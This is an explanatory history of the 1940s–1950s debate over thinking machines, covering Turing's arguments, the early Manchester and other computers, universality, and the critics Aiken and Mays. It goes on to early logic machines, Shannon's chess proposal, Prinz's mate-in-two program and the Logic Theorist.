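# Could reasoning be mechanised? The case against thinking machines in the 1940s and 1950s

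## Computers and the people who used them, 1945 to 1955

Between the end of the Second World War and about 1960, scientists, engineers and philosophers argued over whether a machine could reason. The argument was prompted by the electronic digital computer, a machine that works on separate symbols by following coded instructions. A few mathematicians thought that such a machine might one day reason as people do. Alan Turing (1912–1954), an English mathematician who had broken German codes during the war, made the fullest case for this view. Many eminent people thought the idea confused or plainly false, for several separate reasons. People at the time used the phrase "thinking machine" for a machine that would reason in any field and not only calculate.

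Most of the recorded debate is British, and much of it took place at the University of Manchester, where one of the first computers ran and several of the sharpest critics taught.

### Human computers and mechanical procedures

Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, businesses, government departments and research establishments employed many thousands of clerks to calculate by fixed rules, and a "computing machine" was any machine that did their work. A human computer worked from a list of instructions, with a desk calculator and plenty of paper, and did not need to know what the calculation was for.

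Say the job is to find the largest number, other than 12 itself, that divides exactly into 12. The instructions might run: write down 11; divide 12 by it; if there is a remainder, take one off and try again; if there is none, stop and report the number. Somebody who has never heard of factors can do this and will arrive at 6. A method like this is a mechanical procedure: rules fix every step, and whoever carries it out needs no insight. Turing and Brooker (1952), in *Programmers' Handbook for the Manchester Electronic Computer Mark II*, described the electronic computer as a device for any "rule of thumb" process open to "a human operator working in a disciplined but unintelligent manner". (By rule of thumb they meant an exact rule. The phrase now suggests a rough one.)

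*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the central article in the debate, starts from the same comparison between machines and human computers. Turing described a human computer who follows a book of rules and has no authority to depart from it. He admitted that the book was "a convenient fiction", since real human computers remember what they have to do. To program a machine, he wrote, one asks the human computer how he does the job and translates the answer into a table of instructions. Whether people can always explain how they do a job became one of the main points of dispute.

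### Store, executive unit and control

Turing divided the digital computer into three parts. The store holds information and corresponds to the clerk's paper, including the paper on which his rules are printed. The executive unit carries out individual operations, such as adding two numbers. The control makes sure that the machine follows the instructions correctly and in the right order. It corresponds to the clerk himself, though Turing and Brooker remarked that the control could be quite simple because a programmer can make written instructions so explicit.

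The store consists of numbered positions, each holding a small packet of digits. One of the Manchester engineers, F. C. Williams, remembered being told that numbers "could live in houses with addresses". In Turing's example a packet is ten decimal digits long, and an instruction takes up exactly one packet. His sample instruction is 6809430217, which comes apart as follows:

- 6809 is the position of one number.
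- 4302 is the position of another number.
- 17 is the code for the operation, here "add the two and put the result back in the second position".

If position 6809 holds 25 and position 4302 holds 100, the instruction changes 4302 to 125 and leaves 6809 at 25. The control then carries out the instructions in the following positions, in order.

Some instructions break that order by sending the control to a stated position, either always or only on a condition. For example, if position 4505 contains 0, the control goes to 6707 for the next instruction, and otherwise it carries straight on. This lets a short list of instructions do a long calculation. Turing compared it to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning on his way to school. She can ask him afresh each day, or she can pin up one notice in the hall, which he reads every morning and destroys when he comes home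 with the shoes. The rules for finding a factor work like the notice, so the list is no longer for a six-digit number than for the number 12.

Most real machines used only the symbols 0 and 1, because an electronic switch is either on or off. Each 0 or 1 is a binary digit, or bit.

### The stored program

Because instructions are numbers, a stored-program computer can keep them in the same store as the numbers they work on. An operator can give the machine a new task by loading different digits instead of rewiring it, and the machine can fetch its instructions at electronic speed.

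It also means that a program can do arithmetic on its own instructions. Suppose the machine has to add up the numbers in positions 6809, 6810, 6811 and so on. After each addition, the program adds 1,000,000 to the instruction 6809430217, which turns it into 6810430217, so the same line of the program now adds the next number. In a London lecture in 1947, Turing described this as a way to make machines that learn.

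The idea goes back to an abstract "universal machine" that Turing described in 1936. John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician at Princeton, made it widely known through a 1945 draft report on a planned American computer, the EDVAC. Turing read that report before writing his own design later that year for the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a machine planned for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a government laboratory near London. *Turing's Zeitgeist* (Carpenter and Doran, 2014) describes the 48-page typescript as a complete and quite detailed design, with circuit diagrams, sample programs and a proposal that the machine might play chess. Turing estimated the cost at £11,200, about twenty times his salary, but this estimate was far too low.

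How to divide the credit is still in dispute. Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* stresses that von Neumann repeatedly said the fundamental idea was Turing's. *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*, a page on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, traces the layout of the first Manchester machine mainly to von Neumann's group. The two claims are compatible, since the origin of the idea is a separate question from the origin of the machine's layout.

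### The machines

British codebreakers had a large electronic computer, Colossus, from early 1944, but it stayed secret until the 1970s, so Turing could not mention it in public. The best-known computer was ENIAC, which J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly completed at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945. The US Army wanted it to calculate tables for aiming artillery. At first it had no stored program, so operators had to set it up for each new job with plugs and switches, which could take days.

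The first computer to run a program from its own electronic store was a small test machine at Manchester, soon nicknamed the "Baby". Williams and his colleague Tom Kilburn, who had worked on radar during the war, built it to try out a new kind of memory that kept bits as spots of charge on the face of a cathode ray tube. The store held 32 words of 32 bits, or 1,024 bits (Williams and Kilburn, 1951). The machine could subtract but had no instruction for adding, and the operators read the answer off a screen.

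The Baby's first successful run, on 21 June 1948, was the factor-finding job described above. ETHW repeats a popular version in which that run lasted 52 minutes. The University of Manchester's *The Baby* gives a more careful account, in which the first number was quite small and the 52-minute run came within days, when the team had worked up to 2^18 (262,144). That run took about 2.1 million instructions, or some 670 a second. The program had no insight to shorten the search. It tried every number downwards from 262,143 until it reached 131,072, although anyone who notices that 262,144 is even can name the answer at once.

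At Cambridge, Maurice Wilkes and his team ran their first program on EDSAC on 6 May 1949. EDSAC stored its digits as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury, read its programs from paper tape, and took 4.5 milliseconds to do a multiplication. ETHW rates it as much more capable and polished than the Baby.

The NPL took longer to build a computer. Its director halted work on a small test version of Turing's design in 1947, and in 1948 Turing, fed up, left for Manchester. His former colleagues finished a cut-down model, the Pilot ACE, which ran its first program on 10 May 1950. It had only a few per cent of the memory he had asked for, but its clock of a million pulses a second made it the fastest computer in the world for some time.

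During 1949 the Baby grew into the machine that Turing used. It had four storage tubes, with a rotating magnetic drum as backing storage. In *The Pilot Machine*, an appendix to his programming manual, Turing gives 1.8 milliseconds for an ordinary instruction, about twelve times that for an average multiplication, and 60 milliseconds for a transfer to or from the drum.

He admits that the machine had many faults. Writing to the drum went wrong so badly that users did most of their computing with the writing power switched off. The hand punch tended to turn ones into zeros. The tape reader was on a different floor because it caused electrical interference, and the intercom between the rooms was hard to hear. Sometimes the machine went out of control and ran through the whole tape. Users attempted only three full-scale problems: a search for large primes of the form 2^p − 1, a check of the Riemann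 hypothesis (a conjecture about the distribution of primes) over a small range, and the tracing of light rays through a lens.

The university shut down this machine in the summer of 1950. Ferranti, a Manchester electrical firm, delivered a properly engineered successor on 12 February 1951, and it was in operation by July. An addition took 1.2 milliseconds and a multiplication 2.16. The machine gave off 25 kilowatts of heat. *The Construction and Operation of the Manchester University Computer* (Pollard and Lonsdale, 1953) reports that its engineers worked out maintenance procedures to keep it running continuously for five days each week. Ferranti called the new machine its Mark I, while Turing called it the Mark II because it was the second he had worked with at Manchester.

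### How much the Manchester machine could hold

Turing measured a machine by how many different states it could be in. A wheel that clicks round between three positions has three states. The "storage capacity" is the logarithm of that number to the base two, which is the same as the number of bits needed to tell the states apart. For the wheel it comes to about 1.6. For the Manchester machine Turing did the sum by adding up the parts:

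| Part | Bits |
|---|---|
| 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 | 163,840 |
| 8 electronic tubes of 1,280 | 10,240 |
| Miscellaneous | about 300 |
| Total | 174,380 |

Elsewhere on the same page he uses the rounder figure of 165,000, which is close to the drum alone.

Teleprinters of the period used five bits for each character, so the Manchester machine's 174,380 bits could hold about 35,000 characters. That is a little under 6,000 English words, roughly half the length of the article in which Turing calculated the figure, and the store also had to hold the program. Turing compared the machine with a human computer who has 100 sheets of paper, each with room for 50 lines of 30 digits. Those sheets hold about as much as three Manchester machines.

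Even this overstated the storage of the machine that Turing described in October 1950 as "now working" in Manchester. The eight tubes belong to the Ferranti computer, which had not yet arrived. The machine he had been using had four tubes and at most 30 working tracks, about 82,000 bits in all, and for most of its life it had no more than 15 tracks. The slip matters little to his argument, because he said he was asking whether "imaginable computers" could pass for human, not whether those then available could. But it does show how far beyond the existing equipment anyone had to look to take the question seriously.

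### What people used them for

Early computers mostly did arithmetic that human computers would otherwise have done. At Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, rooms full of clerks with desk calculators had struggled with the wartime calculations, and von Neumann's interest in computers grew partly out of that. DEUCE, the commercial version of the Pilot ACE, went on sale in the mid-1950s. Its owners used it for aircraft and reactor design, weapons research, income tax tables, map making and choosing sites for power stations. Computers were first used for office work a little later than for science. The catering company J. Lyons had its own computer, LEO, working in September 1951 and afterwards used it for payroll.

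Very few people had seen one of these machines. There were about 60 stored-program computers in the world in 1953, most of them prototypes, according to ETHW. Manchester trained 104 people to use its Ferranti computer in 1955, a busy year. In 1946 the NPL's director, Sir Charles Darwin, thought it quite possible that one machine would meet the whole country's needs. Nearly everyone with an opinion on thinking machines must have formed it from lectures, the radio or newspapers, which often called computers "electronic brains".

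### The people

Eight names come up again and again, and six of these people worked at Manchester at some point.

- Alan Turing designed the ACE and from 1948 was deputy director of the Manchester computing laboratory.
- Max Newman had taught Turing at Cambridge and led the section that used Colossus. As professor of mathematics at Manchester he started the computer project there.
- Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist, moved from Manchester to Cambridge in 1946 and carried much of the early news of American designs to Britain.
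- Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, was the best-known medical critic of the idea.
- Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester who had turned to philosophy, held that people know more than they can state as rules.
- Wolfe Mays taught philosophy at Manchester and published a reply to Turing in 1952.
- Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.
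- John von Neumann led the computer project at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and compared computers with the nervous system.

### Chronology, 1945 to 1960

Most of the computing dates follow the timeline in Copeland and Proudfoot.

- 1945: Von Neumann circulates the EDVAC report. Eckert and Mauchly complete ENIAC. Turing joins the NPL and writes the ACE design.
- 1946: The Royal Society gives Newman the money for a computing laboratory at Manchester.
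- 1947: Turing lectures in London on machines that could learn from experience.
- 1948: The Baby runs its first program. Turing moves to Manchester and writes a report, "Intelligent Machinery", which he never publishes. Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*.
- 1949: EDSAC starts work. Jefferson gives a lecture in London, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", against the idea of a machine with a mind.
- 1950: The Pilot ACE starts work. Turing publishes "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" in October.
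- 1951: Ferranti delivers its first computer to Manchester. A program that solves simple chess problems runs on it in November.
- 1952: Christopher Strachey's program plays a complete game of draughts at Manchester.
- 1954: Turing dies, aged 41.
- 1956: A summer project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire takes the name "artificial intelligence".
- 1958: The full-scale ACE starts work at the NPL. Polanyi publishes *Personal Knowledge*.
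- 1959: The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas reads a paper arguing, from a theorem in mathematical logic, that minds are not machines. It appears in print in 1961.

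## One machine for every task: the idea and the disbelief

Turing's case for thinking machines rested on the result that a digital computer, given the right program, can do the work of a very wide class of machines. He called such a computer a universal machine. Many people who built or used computers doubted the idea or thought it had little practical importance.

The wide class consists of discrete-state machines, which jump between clearly separate states. Turing conceded that, strictly speaking, no such machine exists, because everything moves continuously. A light switch passes through positions between off and on, but for most purposes one can ignore them. A universal machine is a digital computer that, with enough storage and the right program, can imitate any discrete-state machine, meaning that it gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

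### A wheel with three positions

Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round through 120 degrees once a second. Somebody outside can stop it with a lever, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. If q1, q2 and q3 are the positions, this table gives the wheel's next position from its last one:

| | Last at q1 | Last at q2 | Last at q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever off | q2 | q3 | q1 |
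| Lever on | q1 | q2 | q3 |

The lamp is lit at q3 and dark at the other two positions. If the wheel starts at q1 with the lever off, it is at q2 after one second and at q3 after two, when the lamp comes on. If somebody now pulls the lever, the wheel stays at q3 with the lamp lit. When they let go, it moves to q1 and the lamp goes out.

Anyone who has the table, the starting position and a record of the lever's positions can predict whether the lamp will be lit at any later step. Turing contrasted this with the universe as a whole, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors do not grow like that in a discrete-state machine, because a wheel half a degree out of place is still in state q2.

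### How a computer imitates the wheel

The table is only a list of numbers, so it can go into a computer's store. Suppose positions 101 to 103 hold 2, 3 and 1 (the row for "lever off"), positions 201 to 203 hold 1, 2 and 3 (the row for "lever on"), and positions 301 to 303 hold 0, 0 and 1 for the lamp. One more position holds the wheel's present state. Once a second the program goes through these steps:

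1. Read the lever.
2. Add the present state to 100 if the lever is off, or to 200 if it is on, and fetch the number stored at that position.
3. Record that number as the new state.
4. Add 300 to the new state, fetch the number stored there, and light the lamp if it is 1.

With the wheel at q2 and the lever off, the program goes to position 102 and finds a 3, then goes to position 303, finds a 1 and lights the lamp. The same steps will imitate a turnstile if the store holds different numbers, because none of the steps is specific to wheels.

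Nobody could write out such a table for a complicated machine. The Manchester computer had about 2^165,000 possible states, and its table would need a column for each. Instead, the programmer stores the imitated machine's present state as a string of digits and writes rules for working out the next state. So a computer that imitates another needs room for a copy of the other's store and for a program that carries out the other's instructions one by one.

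Turing wrote that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design new machines for new computing jobs. The Manchester machine carried out about 550 ordinary instructions a second, and the wheel program needs perhaps a dozen, so it would keep up easily. But if it spent a dozen instructions on each instruction of another computer, it would give the same answers at a twelfth of the speed. Turing counted even the Analytical Engine as universal, though he put its speed at about a hundredth of the Manchester machine's. The mathematician Charles Babbage planned this computer of wheels and cards in the nineteenth century but never finished it. A delay may not matter much in a calculation, but a machine that has to hold a conversation will fail if its answers come an hour late.

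Storage sets the other limit. Turing compared three Manchester machines with 100 sheets of paper by counting states. At 50 lines a sheet and 30 digits a line, the paper has room for 150,000 digits, which can be filled in 10^150,000 ways. One decimal digit is worth about 3.32 bits (the base-two logarithm of 10), so the paper holds about 498,000 bits. Each machine has 2^165,000 states. Combining machines multiplies their states and adds their storage capacities, so three machines have 2^495,000 states and hold 495,000 bits, about the same as the paper.

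Universality also let Turing ask about one digital computer instead of every machine that anyone might invent. His question became whether that computer, with more storage, more speed and a suitable program, could pass for a person in the imitation game, his test by typed questions. Someone who answered "never" was then making a claim about all possible programs.

### Did the theory guide the builders?

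Turing described his universal machine in "On Computable Numbers", a 1936 paper on mathematical logic. It was an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols, one square at a time, on an endless paper tape. If the tape carries a coded description of any other machine of this kind, the universal machine does whatever that machine would do. Turing used it in proving that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in symbolic logic.

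Many writers trace the computers of the 1940s directly to this paper. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, has written that the stored-program computer "is built to implement a logical idea", namely Turing's. Max Newman recalled after Turing's death that Turing was already interested in building such a machine in 1936. Turing himself said in 1947 that digital computers were "practical versions of the universal machine".

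Corry (2017), in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, argues that the straight line from Turing's 1936 paper to the modern computer is mostly hindsight. His best evidence is what Turing tried to build before the war, after he had shown that one machine could do every computing task. In 1937 it was an electric multiplier for work on codes. In 1939 it was a device with pulley wheels, modelled on a tide-predicting machine at Liverpool, for calculations on the Riemann hypothesis. Turing wrote that he could not think of any other use for it. He also noted in about 1945 that the 1936 design would not do as it stood, because the time taken to reach an item on a tape grows with the amount stored.

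Corry is convincing about the years before the war. Even Hodges admits in his biography that there is "not a shred of direct evidence" that Turing was then thinking of building a machine. The evidence for the period after 1945 is mixed. Turing clearly saw his own computer as a universal machine. Von Neumann explained the universal machine clearly in lecture notes, probably written in the second half of 1945, but left it out of his reports on computer design. Other pioneers managed without it. Daylight (2015), in *Towards a Historical Notion of 'Turing—the Father of Computer Science'*, names Howard Aiken at Harvard, Eckert and Mauchly, and the German engineer Konrad Zuse.

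According to *To the First Generation*, a chapter of Ceruzzi's *Reckoners* (1983), speakers at the post-war computer conferences almost never cited Turing, and few of those present knew who he was. Their machines did arithmetic, and they only gradually came to believe that a computer can process anything that people can put into code. In 1950 not every engineer accepted the idea, which helps to explain the disbelief.

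### Aiken's "amazing coincidence"

The best-known expression of doubt is Howard Aiken's. He said that if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as a machine for making out a department store's bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence I have ever encountered". *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021) dates the remark to 1955, while Ceruzzi's *Reckoners* cites page 33 of a volume printed at Darmstadt in 1956. Presumably Aiken gave the lecture in 1955 and the text came out the following year.

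People often quote this to show that a leading computer builder had not grasped universality. In *Unfair to Aiken*, Copeland (2004) objected that they had overlooked the context, and the defence carries some weight because Copeland is one of the strongest champions of Turing's priority. In a passage that Cook reproduces, Copeland explains that Aiken was discussing the practical difference between scientific and business computing. Scientific computing puts a small amount of data through complex processing, while business computing puts a large amount through fairly shallow processing, so a machine designed for the first is far from ideal for the second.

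Lyons developed its computer, LEO, from EDSAC, a computer for scientists, and LEO was already doing office work when Aiken spoke. If Aiken meant that one basic design could not do both jobs, he was already wrong. If he meant that it would do one of them inefficiently, he had a case, and for some years computers were sold accordingly. One of Cook's readers points out that IBM sold the 701 for science and the 702 for business. In the 1960s IBM served both kinds of customer with its System/360, which Fred Brooks, a former student of Aiken's, worked on.

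Aiken's experience may have inclined him to think of machines as built for particular tasks. His Harvard Mark I, completed in 1943, was 51 feet long, read its instructions from paper tape and took up to six seconds to multiply two numbers. Ceruzzi calls it a general-purpose computer, but it mainly printed mathematical tables. Its programmers nicknamed it "Bessie" because it spent so much time on Bessel functions, which engineers use to describe vibrations. It went on producing them until Harvard dismantled it in 1959.

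### How many computers would Britain need?

Low estimates of demand came from the same way of thinking. According to *Douglas Hartree*, a profile on the LEO Computers Society website, Hartree said in 1950 that Cambridge, Manchester and the NPL each had a computer and that Scotland ought to have one, "but that's about all". The remark is second-hand, so the wording may not be exact, but it is close to what Darwin had thought about the NPL's machine in 1946. Popular accounts also claim that Aiken said a handful of computers would serve the whole United States. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found that he did once say "one or two", but about one special kind of use.

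Hartree's figure was more reasonable than it now looks. If a clerk with a desk calculator took ten seconds over an addition, the Ferranti computer, which took 1.2 milliseconds, could add as fast as about 8,000 clerks. Four such machines would have matched more than 30,000, and could plausibly have done all the sums that Britain's human computers were doing. His mistake was to count only those sums. A universal machine can also do work that nobody had thought of as calculation, and it makes calculation so easy that people want much more of it.

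### What machines would "never" do

Turing had met a more general form of this disbelief. People would grant that machines could do everything he had mentioned, then name something that no machine would ever do. Some of the suggestions he listed concern character: kindness, friendliness, resourcefulness, initiative, a sense of humour, and knowing right from wrong. Others concern beauty and pleasure, such as falling in love, making somebody else fall in love, or enjoying strawberries and cream. The rest are more intellectual: using words properly, learning from experience, thinking about itself, making mistakes, behaving in as many different ways as a person, and doing something really new.

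People usually gave no reasons for these claims, and Turing suspected that they were unconsciously generalising from the machines they had seen. A man sees thousands of machines in his life, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and he concludes that all machines must be like this. Turing called this "scientific induction" and thought the sample far too small. Most English children, he wrote, decide in the same way that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He had seen the same thing happen with computers a few years earlier, when people did not believe him if he listed what a digital computer could do without explaining how it was built.

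His reply works best against the complaint that machines lack variety of behaviour. He said this amounts to complaining that a machine cannot have much storage capacity, and that until recently a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. The number of states a machine has does limit how many different things it can do. But a large store does not produce variety by itself, since it could be filled entirely with tables of Bessel functions.

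Turing thought the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. An "error of functioning" is a breakdown, such as a failed valve. Philosophers usually discuss ideal machines, which by definition never break down, so the claim is true of this kind of error. An "error of conclusion" is a false statement in the output, and a machine in perfect order can produce one. It might type "0 = 1" repeatedly, or draw a wrong general conclusion from limited evidence. Accurate arithmetic need not give a machine away in the imitation game, since it could be programmed to give some wrong answers.

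Turing was more tentative about whether a machine could think about itself. When a machine is solving x² − 40x − 11 = 0, he argued, it is natural to call the equation its subject matter. In that limited sense, a machine that helps to write its own programs, or predicts the effect of changing its own structure, has itself as its subject matter. He dismissed the objection that a machine could not enjoy strawberries, remarking that any attempt to make one do so "would be idiotic".

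The Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays objected in *Can Machines Think?* (Mays, 1952) that most items on the list are psychological terms or value judgements. He argued that "enjoyment" has a meaning only by reference to private feelings, so extra storage could not supply it. Turing thought that many of these complaints were the argument from consciousness in disguise. Turing's diagnosis shows that the claim that machines could never do these things rested on weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect success, and he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

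### Logical and physical possibility

Mays had a separate objection to universality. Turing had asked whether one computer would do well in the imitation game if it had adequate storage, enough speed and an appropriate program. Mays replied that all anyone could say was "we just do not know". He cited Kant's principle that a thing may be logically possible without being possible in reality. There is no logical reason why an elephant should not have wings, but there may be important physical reasons.

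Mays thought, though he admitted he might be wrong, that engineers were already finding the optimum size for computers. If so, a computer that could imitate the brain, as large as the Empire State Building and powered by Niagara Falls, would remain in science fiction magazines. He cited Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, who had argued in 1934 that the printing press and the water turbine had already reached the limit of their development. Mays added that machines work best when they take over a single function. The French inventor Vaucanson built a famous mechanical duck that ate and digested, but engineers remember him for his loom.

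The worry about size was sensible, because valves burn out and each extra one adds heat and another possible failure. But Mays gave no figures, and he assumed that a machine with more storage would be bigger.

Mays also disliked the word "mimic". He argued that the programmer does the imitating, since the programmer has to ask the human computer how he works and then code the answer. To Mays, one might as well say that a pianola mimics a pianist, an analogy he called "precise". The analogy is not precise, because a pianola roll plays the same notes whatever happens in the room, while the program for Turing's wheel gives a different sequence of lamp signals for each way of moving the lever, including ways the programmer never considered.

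### How much storage would it take?

Turing did give figures. The last column here compares them with the Manchester machine's full store of 174,380 bits.

| | Bits | Manchester machines |
|---|---|---|
| Practicable with the techniques of 1950 | 10^7 | 57 |
| Enough for the imitation game | 10^9 | 5,700 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10^9 | 11,500 |
| The brain, lowest estimate | 10^10 | 57,000 |
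| The brain, highest estimate | 10^15 | 5.7 billion |

Turing favoured the lower estimates of the brain's storage capacity. He thought that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small part of it and that most of the rest held visual impressions. He would therefore be surprised if playing the imitation game needed more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". He expected computers with that much storage to play it well in about fifty years.

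A sceptic had good reason to doubt the numbers. Estimates for the brain differed by a factor of 100,000, and Turing had chosen a value below the lowest of them, without experimental evidence. Combining 5,700 Ferranti computers to get enough storage would have produced over 140 megawatts of heat, about the output of a power station, since each machine gave off 25 kilowatts. That overstates the problem, because a larger store does not need thousands of extra arithmetic units. Access was a harder problem. Nearly all of the Manchester machine's storage was on the drum, and even if every 60-millisecond transfer moved a whole track of 2,560 bits, reading through 10^9 bits once would have taken six and a half hours.

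On the other hand, growth from 174,380 bits to 10^9 in fifty years required only about twelve and a half doublings, or one every four years. The Ferranti computer held 170 times as much as the Baby had less than three years earlier. Doubts about the date were therefore reasonable in 1950, but the record gave nobody a reason to be confident that storage would stop growing. By 2000, components had shrunk so much that an ordinary desktop computer had about 10^9 bits of working memory.

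Turing's other guess, that the machines probably did not need to run any faster, was less accurate. The language models that now converse convincingly usually take up at least several gigabytes, tens of times his storage figure. They also do billions of arithmetic operations for each word, which would take weeks at the Ferranti computer's speed.

Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people working steadily at that rate for fifty years might fill a store of 10^9 bits, if none of their work was discarded. He wanted a quicker method.

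## Reasoning by machine: logic, chess and theorem proving to 1960

Between 1950 and 1960 several people built machines, or wrote programs for general-purpose computers, to do work that seems to need reasoning. In a narrow sense, reasoning is deduction, which means drawing conclusions from given statements by fixed rules. In a wider sense, it includes deciding what is worth proving, seeing which facts are relevant, and abandoning an approach that isn't working. Many sceptics granted that a machine could deduce but denied that it could do the rest.

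### A logic machine and its critic

Wolfe Mays, the Manchester philosopher and one of the sceptics, worked with Dietrich Prinz, a physicist at Ferranti, to design a machine that tested logical statements using relays (electrically operated switches). They described a machine of this kind in *Nature* in 1950. The Science Museum Group's *Dr. Mays and Dr. Prinz's Relay-operated logic machine* dates the one that Ferranti made to 1951. *Computing Before Computers* traces machines for solving logical problems back to about 1800.

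Mays explained that the operator of such a machine enters the premises, and the machine goes through every combination of true and false, strikes out those that conflict with a premise and displays the rest. Suppose the premises are "if it rains, the pitch is wet", "if the pitch is wet, there is no match" and "it is raining". The statements "it is raining", "the pitch is wet" and "there is no match" can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations. The third premise rules out the four in which it is not raining. The first rules out two more, in which it rains but the pitch is dry. The second rules out the one in which the pitch is wet and the match goes ahead. The only combination left is the one in which it is raining, the pitch is wet and there is no match.

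Mays called this "simply one of classification and sorting" and added that insight "does not come in at all". He thought that a similar machine could do an intelligence test faster than a child, but that nobody would seriously call it intelligent. He cared about how a machine reaches its answer. A man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin into the racing page has not exercised judgement.

He also considered a logical calculus almost the opposite of thinking, because people invented logical symbols to save themselves thought. The output, he argued, remains "a meaningless array of marks" unless somebody translates it back into statements about its subject. He concluded that a machine thinks only "by proxy", through the people who program it and read its results.

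Mays's objection about insight fits his own machine exactly, but it is an objection to a method and would lose force against a machine that found its answers another way. There was a practical reason to look for another method, because the number of combinations doubles with each added statement and passes a billion at thirty statements. His objection about meaning applies to any machine, however it works, so no program could have answered it by performing better. It also applies to a human computer who follows rules without knowing what the calculation is for, though Mays did not discuss that case.

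### Chess

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, thought chess was the best place to start on problems that are not mainly about numbers. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he pointed out that its rules and goal are exact, that it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and that people generally believe playing it well takes thought. If a machine played well, he argued, people would have to "admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or narrow what they meant by "thinking".

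Some games need no search. Ferranti built a machine called Nimrod for the Festival of Britain in 1951 to play Nim, in which two players take turns to remove matches from one of several piles. Bowden, in *Faster Than Thought* (1953), called Nim "a rather elementary game". Shannon described a method for playing it, which is to write the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move will lose.

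Nobody has such a rule for chess. In principle a machine could follow every line of play to the end and work backwards, but Shannon showed that this is impractical. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10^120 lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 3 × 10^106. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need some 10^43 entries.

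He therefore proposed to look a few moves ahead and then estimate who was winning. In his formula, a queen counts for 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with half a point subtracted for each weak pawn and a tenth of a point added for each legal move. If White has a rook against Black's knight and pawn, and 30 legal moves against Black's 25, White is ahead by 5 − 3 − 1 + 0.5, or 1.5 points.

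The program assumes that Black will always choose the reply that is worst for White. In Shannon's illustration White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first. Looking two moves ahead for each side means evaluating about 810,000 positions. A third move for each side brings the total to about 730 million, which would take twelve minutes at a microsecond each.

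Shannon saw that searching to a fixed depth would also give foolish results, because the search might stop after White had taken a queen but before Black took one back. He suggested following only the promising moves and continuing until the exchanges were over. This required someone to specify which moves were promising. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater, in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), remarked that skilled players' concepts are subtle and complex, and that a programmer would have to reduce them to their simplest form. Michael Polanyi doubted that anyone could write such skill down as rules.

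Prinz avoided the difficulty by choosing a problem small enough for complete search. His program, which ran on the Ferranti computer at Manchester in November 1951, solved "mate in two" problems, in which White must force checkmate with his second move. Chess Programming Wiki's *Mate-in-two* reproduces his plan, which has four levels:

1. Make a White move.
2. Make a Black reply.
3. Make a second White move.
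4. Look for any legal Black reply. If there is one, go back to step 3 and try another move. If there is none, count the position as mate, go back to step 2 and try Black's next reply.

If White has a mating answer to every reply, the first move is the solution. Otherwise, the program returns to step 1.

Prinz reported that the program took about 15 minutes to solve one problem. White has only a king, a rook and a pawn, and 16 legal first moves. The right move puts the rook where a pawn can capture it, a sacrifice that people usually consider clever. If Black takes the rook, White's pawn gives mate, and if Black moves his bishop instead, the rook gives mate. The program found this move by trying moves in order, so Mays's description applies to it as well as to the relay machine. But the result also shows that a machine can solve a problem without the insight that people need to solve it.

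In 1953 Bowden expected transatlantic chess matches between machines before long, but progress was slower. According to the Computer History Museum's *First Tests*, Alex Bernstein, an IBM programmer and experienced chess player, wrote a program in 1958 that could play a whole game, but novices could beat it.

### The Logic Theorist

The Americans Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw tried to write a program that would search as people do. Simon was a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Newell and Shaw, a programmer, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that did much of its work for the US Air Force. The mathematician George Pólya's book *How to Solve It* (1945) had introduced many people to "heuristic", his word for the art of discovery, which a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Newell (2024) calls "the art of guided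 search". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often helps but does not guarantee an answer.

*The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) describes a program, usually called the Logic Theorist, that looks for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. In that work, published from 1910 to 1913, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Its second chapter deals with simple statements combined using "not", "or" and "implies", and treats "p implies q" as an abbreviation for "not-p or q".

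One proof from that chapter is of the theorem "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which means that a statement that implies its own denial is false.

1. Take the axiom "(A or A) implies A".
2. Put not-p for A throughout, which gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p".
3. By the definition, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p". Rewriting it gives "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which is the theorem.

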